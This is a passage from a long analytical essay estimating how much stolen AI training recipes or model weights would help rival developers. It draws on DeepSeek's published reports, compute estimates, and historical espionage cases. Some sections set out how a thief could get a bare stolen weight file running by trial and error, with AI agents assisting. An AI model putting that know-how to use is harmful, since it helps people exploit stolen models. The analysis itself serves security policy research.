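Layer normalisation keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, and rotary encoding represents each word's position relative to the others. Sanderson and colleagues class both as compute-independent and conclude that a developer with few chips can still make progress with such methods. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify how the model relates each word to earlier ones. They made the smaller model much worse and the larger one only slightly worse, as one would expect of methods that help at scale.

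The results support the idea that some secrets would help even a thief with little computing power, but the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiments covered only two model sizes and used short training runs, so it's hard to tell whether that decline would continue.

Compute-dependent methods have the largest estimated gains, though some of these estimates are rough. One such method is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Sanderson and colleagues put its gain at 7x to 11x, but the upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed the literature and put the gain at no more than 2x.

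Better data may help small developers more reliably than better model designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale comparison of model designs and open datasets from 2019 to 2025. On an interpretation the article calls naive, most of the progress up to 2024 came from better data and little from better models. If that is even partly right, a thief with few chips should look for the developer's data filters or filtered data before its architecture.

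### How much experimentation a theft saves

A thief also avoids the compute needed to discover the methods, although many methods took surprisingly little. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could now do in little more than a day. The experiments on training a model to predict several tokens at once took the most, at 3.85 × 10²³ operations. Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any, mostly because they do the same mathematics faster and can be checked without a full training run, though some of those nine still required hundreds of chips to test.

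Barnett's estimates add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 1.5% of one training run for the larger thief, but 15 runs, or nearly four years of computing, for the smaller one. The smaller thief therefore saves far more experimentation relative to its computing power, although it can make much less use of the results.

These totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported. If including that work raised the total tenfold, repeating the research would take the larger thief 15% of the compute for a training run. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement also grew by about 2.5x a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ operations by 2028. Two dozen innovations at that level would take the larger thief about a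 quarter of a training run's compute, before counting any failures.

A theft probably saves a large rival the most on testing at scale. Sanderson and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who says the company's researchers try many ideas on small models, test the promising ones on medium-sized models, and then take those that still work into larger experiments. A thief with the final recipe gets a list of methods that have passed every stage. The list is especially valuable for scale-dependent methods, because they may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, and a rival working alone might discard them early.

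The transformer shows that a discovery can take little compute to make and still be hard to recognise. Its original experiments could be run on a few of today's chips, but most of the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to it appears only at much larger scales. Barnett's figures cover the compute used to propose and first test an idea, so they understate the compute needed to learn how much the idea was worth.

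### Wider access or a higher top

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises what a given budget can achieve. If everyone gets the improvement, the largest developers usually stay ahead because they apply it to more compute.

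A theft doesn't follow this pattern because the leader already has the method, so only the thief improves. In the example, the larger thief narrows the leader's advantage from 15x to 5x. To close the rest of the gap, it would need more compute or better methods than the leader's.

The access effect matters most when a thief wants one particular ability. Suppose that finding serious software flaws takes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations of effective compute. The recipe triples the larger thief's effective compute, from half that amount to one and a half times it, which is enough to gain the ability. The smaller thief remains short by a factor of almost 700 even with the recipe. The weights would give both thieves the ability without any training.

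How much the remaining 5x gap matters to the larger thief depends on what the model is used for. Pilz and colleagues observe that programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. For tasks with a ceiling like this, a fifth of the leader's effective compute may be enough. In automated trading, by contrast, a slightly better system can take most of the profit, so a rival that steals the recipe but still has a weaker model may gain very little.

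### When the thief can't buy more chips

A stolen recipe multiplies the thief's compute, so chip export controls reduce what it adds. If controls leave the larger thief with 8,000 chips instead of 32,000, the recipe raises its effective compute from a sixtieth of the leader's to a twentieth, and the gain is smaller still if the recipe helps less at smaller scale. Stolen weights would still give it the leader's model. Controls therefore make weights more attractive relative to recipes for a rival that wants a strong model soon.

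Chip controls also limit how widely the rival can use the stolen model. With 8,000 chips, the rival could serve 35 million people with 10,000 tokens each a day, or only 350,000 people if every task needed 100 times as much reasoning. That limit would hurt a company hoping to sell the model to the public. It would hardly affect an intelligence service, because controls are unlikely to keep a state from obtaining 32 chips.

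But when chips are scarce, a rival would also pay more for efficiency. If it has 8,000 chips, a recipe that triples its effective compute does the work of 16,000 more. If controls have tripled the price of a chip to $90,000, those would cost $1.4 billion. Without controls, the rival would have had 32,000 chips, and the recipe would have done the work of another 64,000, which would have cost $1.9 billion. The controls therefore reduce the extra effective compute by three-quarters but the money saved by only a quarter. If the rival can't buy the chips at any price, better methods may be its only way to train a stronger model. DeepSeek's chief executive, whom Sanderson and colleagues quote, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

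It is less certain that controls also prevent a rival from discovering the methods itself. Barnett argued in 2025 that they were unlikely to, because about half of the 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100s and rival states already had enough hardware for such research. Sanderson and colleagues expect controls to slow the larger, compute-dependent advances without stopping the rest. If both are right, a rival short of chips can discover many of the methods that need little compute on its own. It has most reason to steal those that require large experiments, which are also the most likely to lose value on a small cluster.

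Scale-dependent methods also make secrecy less effective without chip controls. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of these methods as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress won't work without also limiting compute. A rival that keeps adding chips gets more out of the scale-dependent methods it already knows, including published ones such as the transformer, even if it never steals another.

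## Do stolen secrets stay useful across model generations?

A thief can use a stolen method in every model they train later, so its value depends mainly on how soon they would have got it another way. The method persists if it still helps with later models, and it compounds if it also speeds up the discovery of other methods. Compounding could be worth more, but there is much less evidence for it.

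### What a 3x gain is worth two years later

Suppose the leader's methods are three times as efficient as a rival's, and the rival steals all of them. From then on, the leader's methods improve sixfold each year and the rival's threefold. The table shows efficiency relative to the rival's old methods.

| Years after the theft | Leader | Rival with the stolen methods | Rival without them |
|---|---|---|---|
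| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 108 | 27 | 9 |

After two years, the theft still makes the rival three times as efficient as it would otherwise be, the same gain as on the first day. The leader is by then four times as efficient as the rival, but without the theft it would be twelve times as efficient.

The example assumes that the rival would never otherwise have found or read about the stolen methods, and that its own discoveries add to them instead of replacing them. If someone publishes all the methods after a year, the 3x gain disappears once the rival could have been using them without the theft. A real recipe contains many methods that become public at different times. If half of the remaining gain (on a logarithmic scale) becomes public each year, the 3x shrinks to 1.7x after one year and 1.3x after two.

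The advantage from stealing a method doesn't end as soon as the method is published, because a rival working from the paper still needs time to make it work. Suppose a rival needs one month to adapt stolen code but three months to implement the method from a paper. If it steals the code four months before publication, it has the method working after one month instead of seven, a gain of six months.

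Compounding would add to this. With more efficient methods, each experiment takes less compute, and the leader's notes can steer the rival away from ideas that failed. If this raised the rival's own rate of improvement from 3x to 4x a year, the theft would be worth

3 × (4/3)² ≈ 5.3

after two years. If the stolen methods then became public, the rival would lose the 3x but keep a gain of about 1.8x from its additional discoveries, until others made those too.

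### Transferability and shelf life

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name two properties that affect how much an insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other model families, chips, tasks or types of data. Shelf life is how long the insight gives its holder an advantage, until a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. They say some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years, but they don't estimate the shelf life of any particular insight.

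A method can therefore stay useful for decades but be worth stealing only for a very short time. That time may also differ between rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers short of compute have to take risks on radical ways to save it, while those with huge training runs prefer proven recipes because failure costs them more. If that is right, a stolen efficiency trick soon loses its value to a rival that is already looking for similar tricks. Results from experiments that the rival can't afford should stay valuable for longer.

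A secret's value also depends on when it is stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim that a rival who stole reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published would have gained an advantage that "compounded across every subsequent model generation". In the terms used here, most of that advantage is persistence, because it comes from reusing one method.

The example is also weaker than it sounds. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, after using it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. No language model was then good enough to become a useful assistant, so the method was public years before a thief could have used it to build one. OpenAI's later work applying the method to language models would have been a better target, but OpenAI published that too, in the InstructGPT paper of March 2022, eight months before it released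 ChatGPT.

### Four methods and their histories

Google published the transformer in June 2017, and most leading language models still use it. If Google had kept it secret, a thief could have used it in every generation since, gaining more as the models grew. Because Google published it, stealing it shortly beforehand would have put a thief only a few months ahead. Even with the paper public, OpenAI took a year to release its first GPT model.

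The modern form of mixture of experts is slightly older. Google researchers published it in January 2017 and used it in LSTMs. It outlasted the LSTM because it only changes which parts of the network process each token, and by 2020 Google was using it in large transformers. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token.

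The basic idea of mixture of experts has long been public, but the skill of training such models can still be worth stealing. DeepSeek's training runs had sudden jumps in loss, which the team traced to extreme values in the expert layers. It found that the jumps stopped if a slightly older copy of the network chose the experts for each token. This slows training by about 20%, so the software switches it on only after a jump. DeepSeek published the fix but says it does not fully understand why it works.

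OpenAI's 2020 rule for compute-optimal scaling was wrong, so a rival that stole it would have copied the mistake. The rule, which OpenAI's researchers published that January, favoured large models trained on relatively little data. GPT-3, released later that year, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. The Chinchilla paper of March 2022 recommended about 20 tokens per weight. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error partly to using small test models and leaving some of their weights out of the count.

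The Chinchilla rule was not much of a secret among the leading developers either. Buck says in *How useful is the information you get*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it. Developers now follow the exact ratio less closely. DeepSeek trained its smaller V4 model on 32 trillion tokens. The model has 284 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them per token, so it was trained on about 113 tokens per weight, or 2,500 per weight in use. Developers can still use the underlying method of training small models, fitting a curve and calculating how best to split a larger computing budget between model size and training data. But they have to fit the curve again for each new design and allow for the cost of running the finished model.

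### How long did OpenAI's reasoning method stay exclusive?

The most recent of the four histories gives the best measure of how long a secret stays useful, because OpenAI tried to keep the method secret. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1-preview and disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught it to think through problems step by step. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from customers. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding it.

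DeepSeek published its R1 paper on 22 January 2025, 132 days after OpenAI's announcement. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Moonshot published a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model the same week. DeepSeek had already released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and Google had released one in December, but neither explained how it had trained the model.

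Developers that had to wait for a paper therefore went without the method for a little over four months after o1's announcement, while DeepSeek went without it for only about ten weeks. Part of the method was public before o1, since DeepSeek had described its reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024.

An earlier theft would have gained much more. Buck notes that Q*, the project that led to o1, existed by November 2023, so OpenAI kept the work secret for about ten months before release. A thief who stole it in November 2023 would have had up to 14 months before the R1 paper. But the thief would have had an early version of the method, which OpenAI had ten more months to improve. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method.

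Whether DeepSeek discovered its version independently is disputed. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) reports that he gave no details. If R1 depended on OpenAI's outputs, a rival without them might have taken longer, and the stolen method would have stayed useful for longer. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face on this question. He can't rule out that R1 trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thinks other groups' replications show that the recipe probably works without them. Those outputs may therefore have helped DeepSeek, but they probably weren't essential.

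### What DeepSeek kept and what it replaced

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. The V4 technical report is detailed enough to show how much of V3's recipe DeepSeek kept.

| Part of the recipe | Earlier approach | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Transformer | Same |
| Division into experts | DeepSeekMoE | Same, with new routing rules |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Introduced in V3 | Same |
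| Reinforcement-learning algorithm | GRPO | Same, to train specialist models |
| Attention | Sparse attention over individual tokens | Attention over compressed groups of tokens |
| Links between layers | Plain residual connections | Constrained hyper-connections |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Muon for most weights |
| Last stage of post-training | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | Distillation from more than ten specialists |
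| Grading of open-ended answers | A separate model that gives one score | The model itself, with written criteria |

A thief who had stolen the V3 recipe could still have used the first four parts in 2026, but would have fallen behind on the rest. With the replacements, the larger V4 model needs only 27% as much computation per token for a text of one million tokens as V3.2, released in December 2025, and 10% as much memory for intermediate results. But the new attention design includes V3.2's method for selecting which earlier text to consult, so a replacement may still depend on earlier methods.

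Some of the components DeepSeek kept may no longer help. The team says it retained many tested components to reduce risk, which made the design complicated, and that it intends to find out which of them are essential. A thief who copied the recipe would get the same complicated design and might be more reluctant than DeepSeek to remove anything from it.

V4 also shows how much a developer can update its recipe from published work. Independent researchers published Muon in 2024, Moonshot adapted it for large models in early 2025, and DeepSeek then used it in V4. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's gpt-oss release of August 2025 for two smaller techniques. One lets the model give almost no attention to earlier text when none of it is relevant, and the other limits extreme values during training. DeepSeek had both in a finished model eight months after the gpt-oss release.

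### Secrets that expire

Numerical settings are often useful only for the model the developer chose them for. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models in almost the same way, but the smaller one used a peak learning rate of 0.00027 and batches of up to 75.5 million tokens, while the larger one used 0.0002 and up to 94.4 million tokens. A rival training a model of a different size would have to find its own values, though the stolen ones would be a good starting point. Some settings can stay useful even after a change of optimiser. DeepSeek scaled Muon's updates to a similar size to AdamW's so that it could reuse its old learning rates.

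Settings for particular chips expire too, but the reasoning behind them can last. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips constantly send tokens to experts on other chips. DeepSeek calculates that these transfers cause no delay as long as

C / B ≤ 2d

where C is a chip's computing speed, B is the speed of its network connection and d is the width of each expert. For the larger V4 model, the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. For the smaller one, whose experts are narrower, the same formula gives 4,096. A thief could use the formula on other models and chips with the same number formats, while the figure of 6,144 applies only to models with experts of that width. DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping transfers with computation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, where it made general use of the model 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The idea worked on both, but each type of chip needs its own low-level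 code.

A data recipe's value depends on the material it was meant for. DeepSeek largely kept V3's methods of preparing text but filtered out mass-produced, automatically generated pages, because training on them can make models worse. A filter stolen a few years ago might let many of these pages through.

A change elsewhere in the model can also make a method obsolete. PagedAttention divides memory on the assumption that every layer stores its intermediate results in much the same way. V4's layers compress text to different degrees, so DeepSeek had to design another system. Moonshot's version of Muon came with a technique to stop attention scores from growing too large. V4's attention design prevents this in another way, so DeepSeek left the technique out. Both methods still worked for the models they were designed for, and a thief with an older design could have kept using them.

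### From one method to the next

V4's new links between layers are a good example of compounding. In an ordinary transformer, a residual connection carries each layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. ByteDance researchers widened this path into several parallel streams, a method they called hyper-connections. If X stands for the streams and F for the layer, the next state is

BX + C F(AX)

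where A selects the layer's input from the streams, B mixes the streams with one another and C adds the layer's output back to them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many layers. If B amplified the signal by just 10% each time, it would be over 300 times as strong after the larger V4 model's 61 layers.

DeepSeek published its solution in *mHC* (2025). It restricts B to non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and the mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers there are. V4 uses four streams, which makes the affected part of training take 6.7% longer. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites several later variants, including one with a different restriction and one for fine-tuning.

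A rival that stole hyper-connections before publication could have started on the stability problem early. But ByteDance published the original method, and a different company then solved the problem. A rival that kept the method secret would have had to find the solution with its own researchers. The case shows that one method can lead to others, but not that stealing the first would have let a rival discover the rest any faster than researchers did by building on published work.

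### One theft or a continuing source

Suppose methods improve 3x a year and the rival normally learns of each one six months after the leader. A single theft of everything the leader knows is worth

3^(6/12) ≈ 1.7

at first. After three months, the rival would have learned half of it anyway, so the gain is down to 1.3x, and after six months nothing remains. A source inside the developer who reports every new method keeps the gain at 1.7x for as long as the access lasts. Continuing access matters less if the rival would never have found the methods, as in the earlier example, because then even a single theft keeps its full value.

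The faster the leader changes its methods, the more a thief who breaks in only once will miss. Over the next two years, the thief will miss two important methods if the leader adopts one a year, and 24 if it adopts one a month. Less than five months after V3.2, DeepSeek released a model with a new attention design, a different optimiser and a different last stage of training. A rival that spent that time adapting stolen V3.2 code and using it to train a model would have finished with a recipe that DeepSeek had already replaced.

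A source can also correct or update secrets that a rival stole earlier. For example, a source could have told the rival that the 2020 scaling rule was mistaken, or passed on ten months of improvements to Q*.

Buck gives the only estimate of what such access is worth. He guesses that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the staff he asked gave a similar median estimate. If methods improve 3x a year, a 2.5-month lead is worth only about 1.3x, and at 10x a year it is worth about 1.6x. But Buck was judging how useful the information is for AI safety, and he already hears a lot from people at these companies. A foreign developer with fewer contacts would probably gain more.

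Buck thinks technical methods have been the least important part of what insiders know, partly because open-weight models are so close to closed ones, though distillation may hide a larger gap. Buck adds that companies restrict what staff can see, but a technical employee probably still knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and outsiders don't. The lead may grow if AI speeds up research and the leading company delays its releases.

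A rival could combine the two approaches by stealing the whole codebase once and then relying on a source for updates. The updates could be short, such as news that the developer has changed its optimiser or dropped a reward scheme. Each contact risks exposing the source, but if the developer catches the source, the rival keeps what it has already learned. It then goes back to learning of new methods six months late and loses its existing lead within half a year.

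## What must a rival already know to use what it steals?

A rival that steals a recipe still has to understand it, adapt it to its own data and chips, and notice when something goes wrong. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. They first studied it in companies learning from one another, but the concept also applies to stolen knowledge.

### Why knowledge helps those who already have some

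Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, because people learn new things more easily when they can connect them to something familiar. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively.

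On this theory, a company's own research produces new results and also maintains its staff's ability to understand other people's research. The second benefit is largest when outside knowledge is complex or was not developed with the company's needs in mind. A stolen training recipe is usually both complex and designed for another developer's chips and data. The company's own research would not help it use outside knowledge that required no special expertise, and stolen weights come closer to that case.

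Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity simply by hiring experts, because much of the knowledge that matters is unwritten and specific to the firm, and new technical staff take a long time to fit in. One expert who explains outside ideas to everyone else isn't enough either, because the others need some background to use the explanation.

A researcher's experience at one company seems to be more useful at another in AI than in some other industries, because AI developers use much of the same software and basic design. Mistral released a competitive model five months after two of the researchers behind LLaMA helped found it. But as founders, those two could build a team around what they knew, whereas a rival that recruits one defector has to fit that person into an existing team.

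The theory also predicts what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which new ideas are important. The longer it waits, the more it has to learn before it can use any of them.

### What East Germany gained from espionage

The Stasi, East Germany's state security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate how much the East German economy gained from the information. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data and method in detail, though some of its estimates differ from the published ones.

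The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had labelled each item with keywords, and Glitz and Meyersson matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could place concerned computers and electronics. For each industry, they then compared total factor productivity in the two Germanies, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital used. In simplified form, they estimated

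Δ ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ × (S / Y) + other factors

where A_W and A_E are West and East German productivity, S is the number of stolen items that arrived over three years, and Y is the East German industry's output in millions of euros. The left-hand side is the change in the productivity gap over the next three years. The other factors include patents and the size of the gap at the start. Their main estimate of ρ was −0.049, so an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by about 7%.

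Glitz and Meyersson looked for signs that the Stasi had stolen most in industries that were going to catch up anyway. The stolen information had no clear effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive it. Their estimate based on informants already active in 1970, before the Stasi could have responded to later trends, showed a slightly larger benefit.

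In the published paper, Glitz and Meyersson conclude that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. That is a substantial benefit, but most of the gap remained. In their working paper, they estimate that West German productivity in 1989 was nearly three times the East German level.

The benefit depended heavily on how far behind an industry was. The table shows the working paper's estimates of ρ. A more negative ρ means that each item did more to close the gap.

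| Productivity gap at the start | Estimated effect per item |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Largest quarter | −0.032 (not statistically significant) |

An item was worth about 12 times as much to the industries closest to West Germany as to those furthest behind. The exact ratio is unreliable because there were only 16 industries, but the pattern is what absorptive capacity predicts. Other economists had found the reverse for ordinary research, which tends to bring larger returns to industries that are further behind.

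A large volume of stolen information can partly make up for difficulty in using it. In computers and electronics, West German productivity was 5.2 times the East German level in 1989, and Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have been 6.6 times without East German espionage. The gap had still grown since 1972.

East German companies knew enough to ask for specific items. In November 1986, Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optical equipment and electronics, ordered "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip" from the Stasi. Informants delivered some of them in 1988. Recognising what was useful was harder. The Stasi gave its top mark to only 2.8% of the items it graded, and these appear to account for most of the benefit. Items with low marks also seem to have helped somewhat, while those with average marks did not. This pattern may be statistical noise, or the Stasi's evaluators may have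 misjudged some of what they had.

### Did theft replace East Germany's own research?

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Each extra item per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer applications, compared with an average of 0.313. Glitz and Meyersson simulated what would have happened without espionage and found that additional research at home would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. Research may have fallen less than patent applications did, because a company has less reason to patent something it has copied.

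If theft does replace research, it could eventually weaken a thief's ability to use what it steals. An AI developer that copied a rival's recipes for several years might save a good deal of money but then face a form of lockout, in which none of its staff understood the next recipe well enough to adapt it. Glitz and Meyersson did not test whether this happened in East Germany, where stolen information kept arriving until the end.

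East Germany was also unusually well placed to learn from its target because they shared a language and, until 1945, an industrial history. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), the Soviet Union continually struggled to use stolen technology during the Cold War, and its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet nuclear programme was an exception. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall separately passed on the American design for a plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for the bomb they tested in August 1949. Because the two accounts matched, the design was less likely to be American disinformation. Soviet scientists still checked the stolen data repeatedly and adapted it to their own programme.

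The Soviets also had to produce the plutonium. Most of the American effort had gone into making nuclear material rather than designing the bomb, and spies could not supply the factories. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks checking the stolen information took so much work that it's unclear whether espionage saved any time, although it removed a lot of uncertainty.

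On either view, Soviet scientists could use the design because they were nearly able to produce one themselves. Without spies, they would probably have built a bomb within a few more years. An AI developer with a stolen recipe is in a similar position, since it may be able to check individual parts cheaply but can't be sure the whole recipe works until it has paid for a large training run.

### Running a model from a bare file of weights

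Stolen weights require much less expertise to use. The hardest case is when the thief has the weights of an unreleased model but no code or description of the architecture. In a discussion of this case on the forum LessWrong, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant pointed out that the tables of numbers in the file would probably have informative names, and that the thief could test the standard activation functions one by one to see which gave the best benchmark results.

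Another participant guessed that the work could take from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. At the upper end, the thief would effectively never succeed. The participant cited Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which took a fair amount of work to run properly even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. These guesses are informal, but it makes sense that an architecture with more new ideas would take longer to get working.

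If the design is mostly standard, the thief can find the missing details by trial and error. Suppose the stolen file doesn't show which of five activation functions the model uses, which of four ways it encodes word order, or in which of three places it normalises its internal values. The thief can run some text through each of the 60 combinations, and most of the wrong ones will probably produce nonsense or noticeably worse answers. Free software for running open-weight models already includes the common options, so the thief would need to write very little code.

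If a stolen model has an unfamiliar design, the thief has no list of options to try. DeepSeek's V4, for example, compresses groups of tokens before applying attention and passes several parallel streams between its layers. A thief who had only the weights would see extra tables of numbers without knowing how the model uses them. DeepSeek explained both features in its technical report, but a closed developer would not publish such details.

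A thief will rarely have the weights without any of the code. Participants in the discussion thought that anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal at least part of the code too, because the developer's own servers need it to run the model. A thief with both needs competent engineers to operate the model, but not researchers who could have designed it.

### Carrying out a stolen recipe

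A rival can usually tell within minutes whether a stolen model works. If it instead trains a model from a stolen training recipe, it may not notice a mistake for weeks, and by then the training run will have used a lot of computing power.

The first difficulty is the data. A stolen recipe may describe the developer's filters, but unless the thief also steals the filtered text, it has to gather its own and check that the filters work as intended. The RedPajama team had trouble with this even though Meta had published a description of its data.

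The training run then has to stay stable on thousands of chips. A sudden jump in the loss can come from bad data, an unsuitable learning rate, a faulty chip or a programming error, and each needs a different remedy. DeepSeek's fix for such jumps in V4 would help a rival that had the same problem, but a rival using different chips might have another problem and would need people who could diagnose it.

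Even a developer using its own recipe has to run many experiments. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model with 32 billion weights. Training cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour, mostly for applying the best recipe the team already had. To choose a learning rate for one stage of fine-tuning, the team tried four values at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Those runs used about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000, and evaluating and combining the results took about 12 more hours. The learning-rate search for the next stage should have taken 18 hours, but problems with the cluster stretched it over several days.

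For reinforcement learning, the team had less theory to guide it and needed several experiments to find settings that suited its base model. A thief with the same settings but a different base model would have to repeat much of this work. The experiments are cheap for a large company, but its staff still need to know which settings to vary and whether a disappointing result comes from a bad method or their own mistake.

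A rival has to judge which results from small experiments will carry over to the full model. A stolen recipe contains the developer's conclusions about this but may not explain the reasons. Once the rival changes the size of the model or the mix of data, it has to decide for itself which conclusions still hold.

### What DeepSeek spent before its $5.6 million run

The cost of a final training run includes little of this work, as DeepSeek's V3 shows. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the following chip-hours, priced at a rental rate of $2 each.

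| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The number of hours is plausible, although some people doubted these figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3.

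The low total has more to do with what DeepSeek counted. It used 2,048 chips for less than two months and counted only what renting them for that time would cost. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $61 million to buy, or 11 times as much. DeepSeek also explicitly excluded its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes.

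Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis estimate of over $500 million for DeepSeek's hardware, about 90 times the cost of V3's final run. Even if only a tenth of that paid for the experiments behind V3, those experiments cost nine times as much as the run. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis also put DeepSeek's total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

DeepSeek had also gained expertise from its earlier models. V3 reused their attention design and division into experts, so the engineers weren't trying these for the first time in an expensive run. As Sanderson and colleagues note, Llama 3.1-405B performed no better than V3, despite taking 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the difference in training time comes to $56 million, though the two models differ in too many ways to credit all of it to DeepSeek's expertise.

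### Who could use a stolen recipe?

A rival that stole the V3 recipe before publication could have avoided many of DeepSeek's failed experiments. But it would still have needed the chips and a team that had trained large models before, not just $5.6 million and a few good programmers. Such a team would have learned much of what it knew from its own failed experiments.

After DeepSeek published V3, Moonshot adapted the architecture for Kimi K2. Moonshot already trained its own models, so this fits the view that a rival needs experience to use algorithmic secrets. But it doesn't prove that less experienced groups would have failed, because they had little reason to try when they could download DeepSeek's weights for free.

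A small team can use some parts of a recipe more easily than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and prompting techniques are relatively cheap and straightforward. Small teams or even individuals could apply them to a free base model even if they couldn't train one themselves. A thief might also use a stolen insight to improve one ability and ignore the rest of the recipe.

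Rivals that are further behind have more to learn but can use less of it. If a rival can make use of only a share a of the leader's advantage, the earlier formula for the value of stolen methods, g^L, becomes

g^(a × L)

Suppose methods improve 3x a year (g = 3). A rival six months behind (L = 0.5) that can use 90% of what it steals (a = 0.9) improves its methods by a factor of 1.6. A rival two years behind that can use only 20% gains about the same, but would gain a factor of 3 if it could use half. The East German results suggest that the usable share, a, falls steeply as the gap widens, but nobody has measured this for AI developers.

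### Can AI assistants supply the missing expertise?

Using a stolen recipe involves much programming, such as moving code to different chips, writing data filters and finding bugs. AI models can now do a good deal of this. In CAISI's program-rewriting test, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download for free, scored about two-thirds as high as Claude Opus 4.8. A thief can therefore get some help from such a model, although rewriting a program is easier than keeping a training run stable on thousands of chips.

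AI assistants should help most where the thief can check the result quickly. With almost no supervision, an AI agent could try all 60 combinations for a bare file of weights. It could also search for the details missing from a published method, because every attempt ends with a score. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team did this kind of search for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Some attempts would take a lot of computing, so a good first guess would still save money. An assistant might also guess well about which methods will work in a much larger model, but the thief would need a large training run to check those guesses.

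Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about relying on one expert also apply to relying on an AI assistant. If only the assistant understands the recipe, the thief's engineers may not notice its mistakes. But the assistant can explain the recipe to every engineer as often as they ask, which a human expert wouldn't have time to do. The thief's staff could then build absorptive capacity faster than the firms Cohen and Levinthal had in mind.

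## What do economic estimates of knowledge depreciation and trade-secret value imply?

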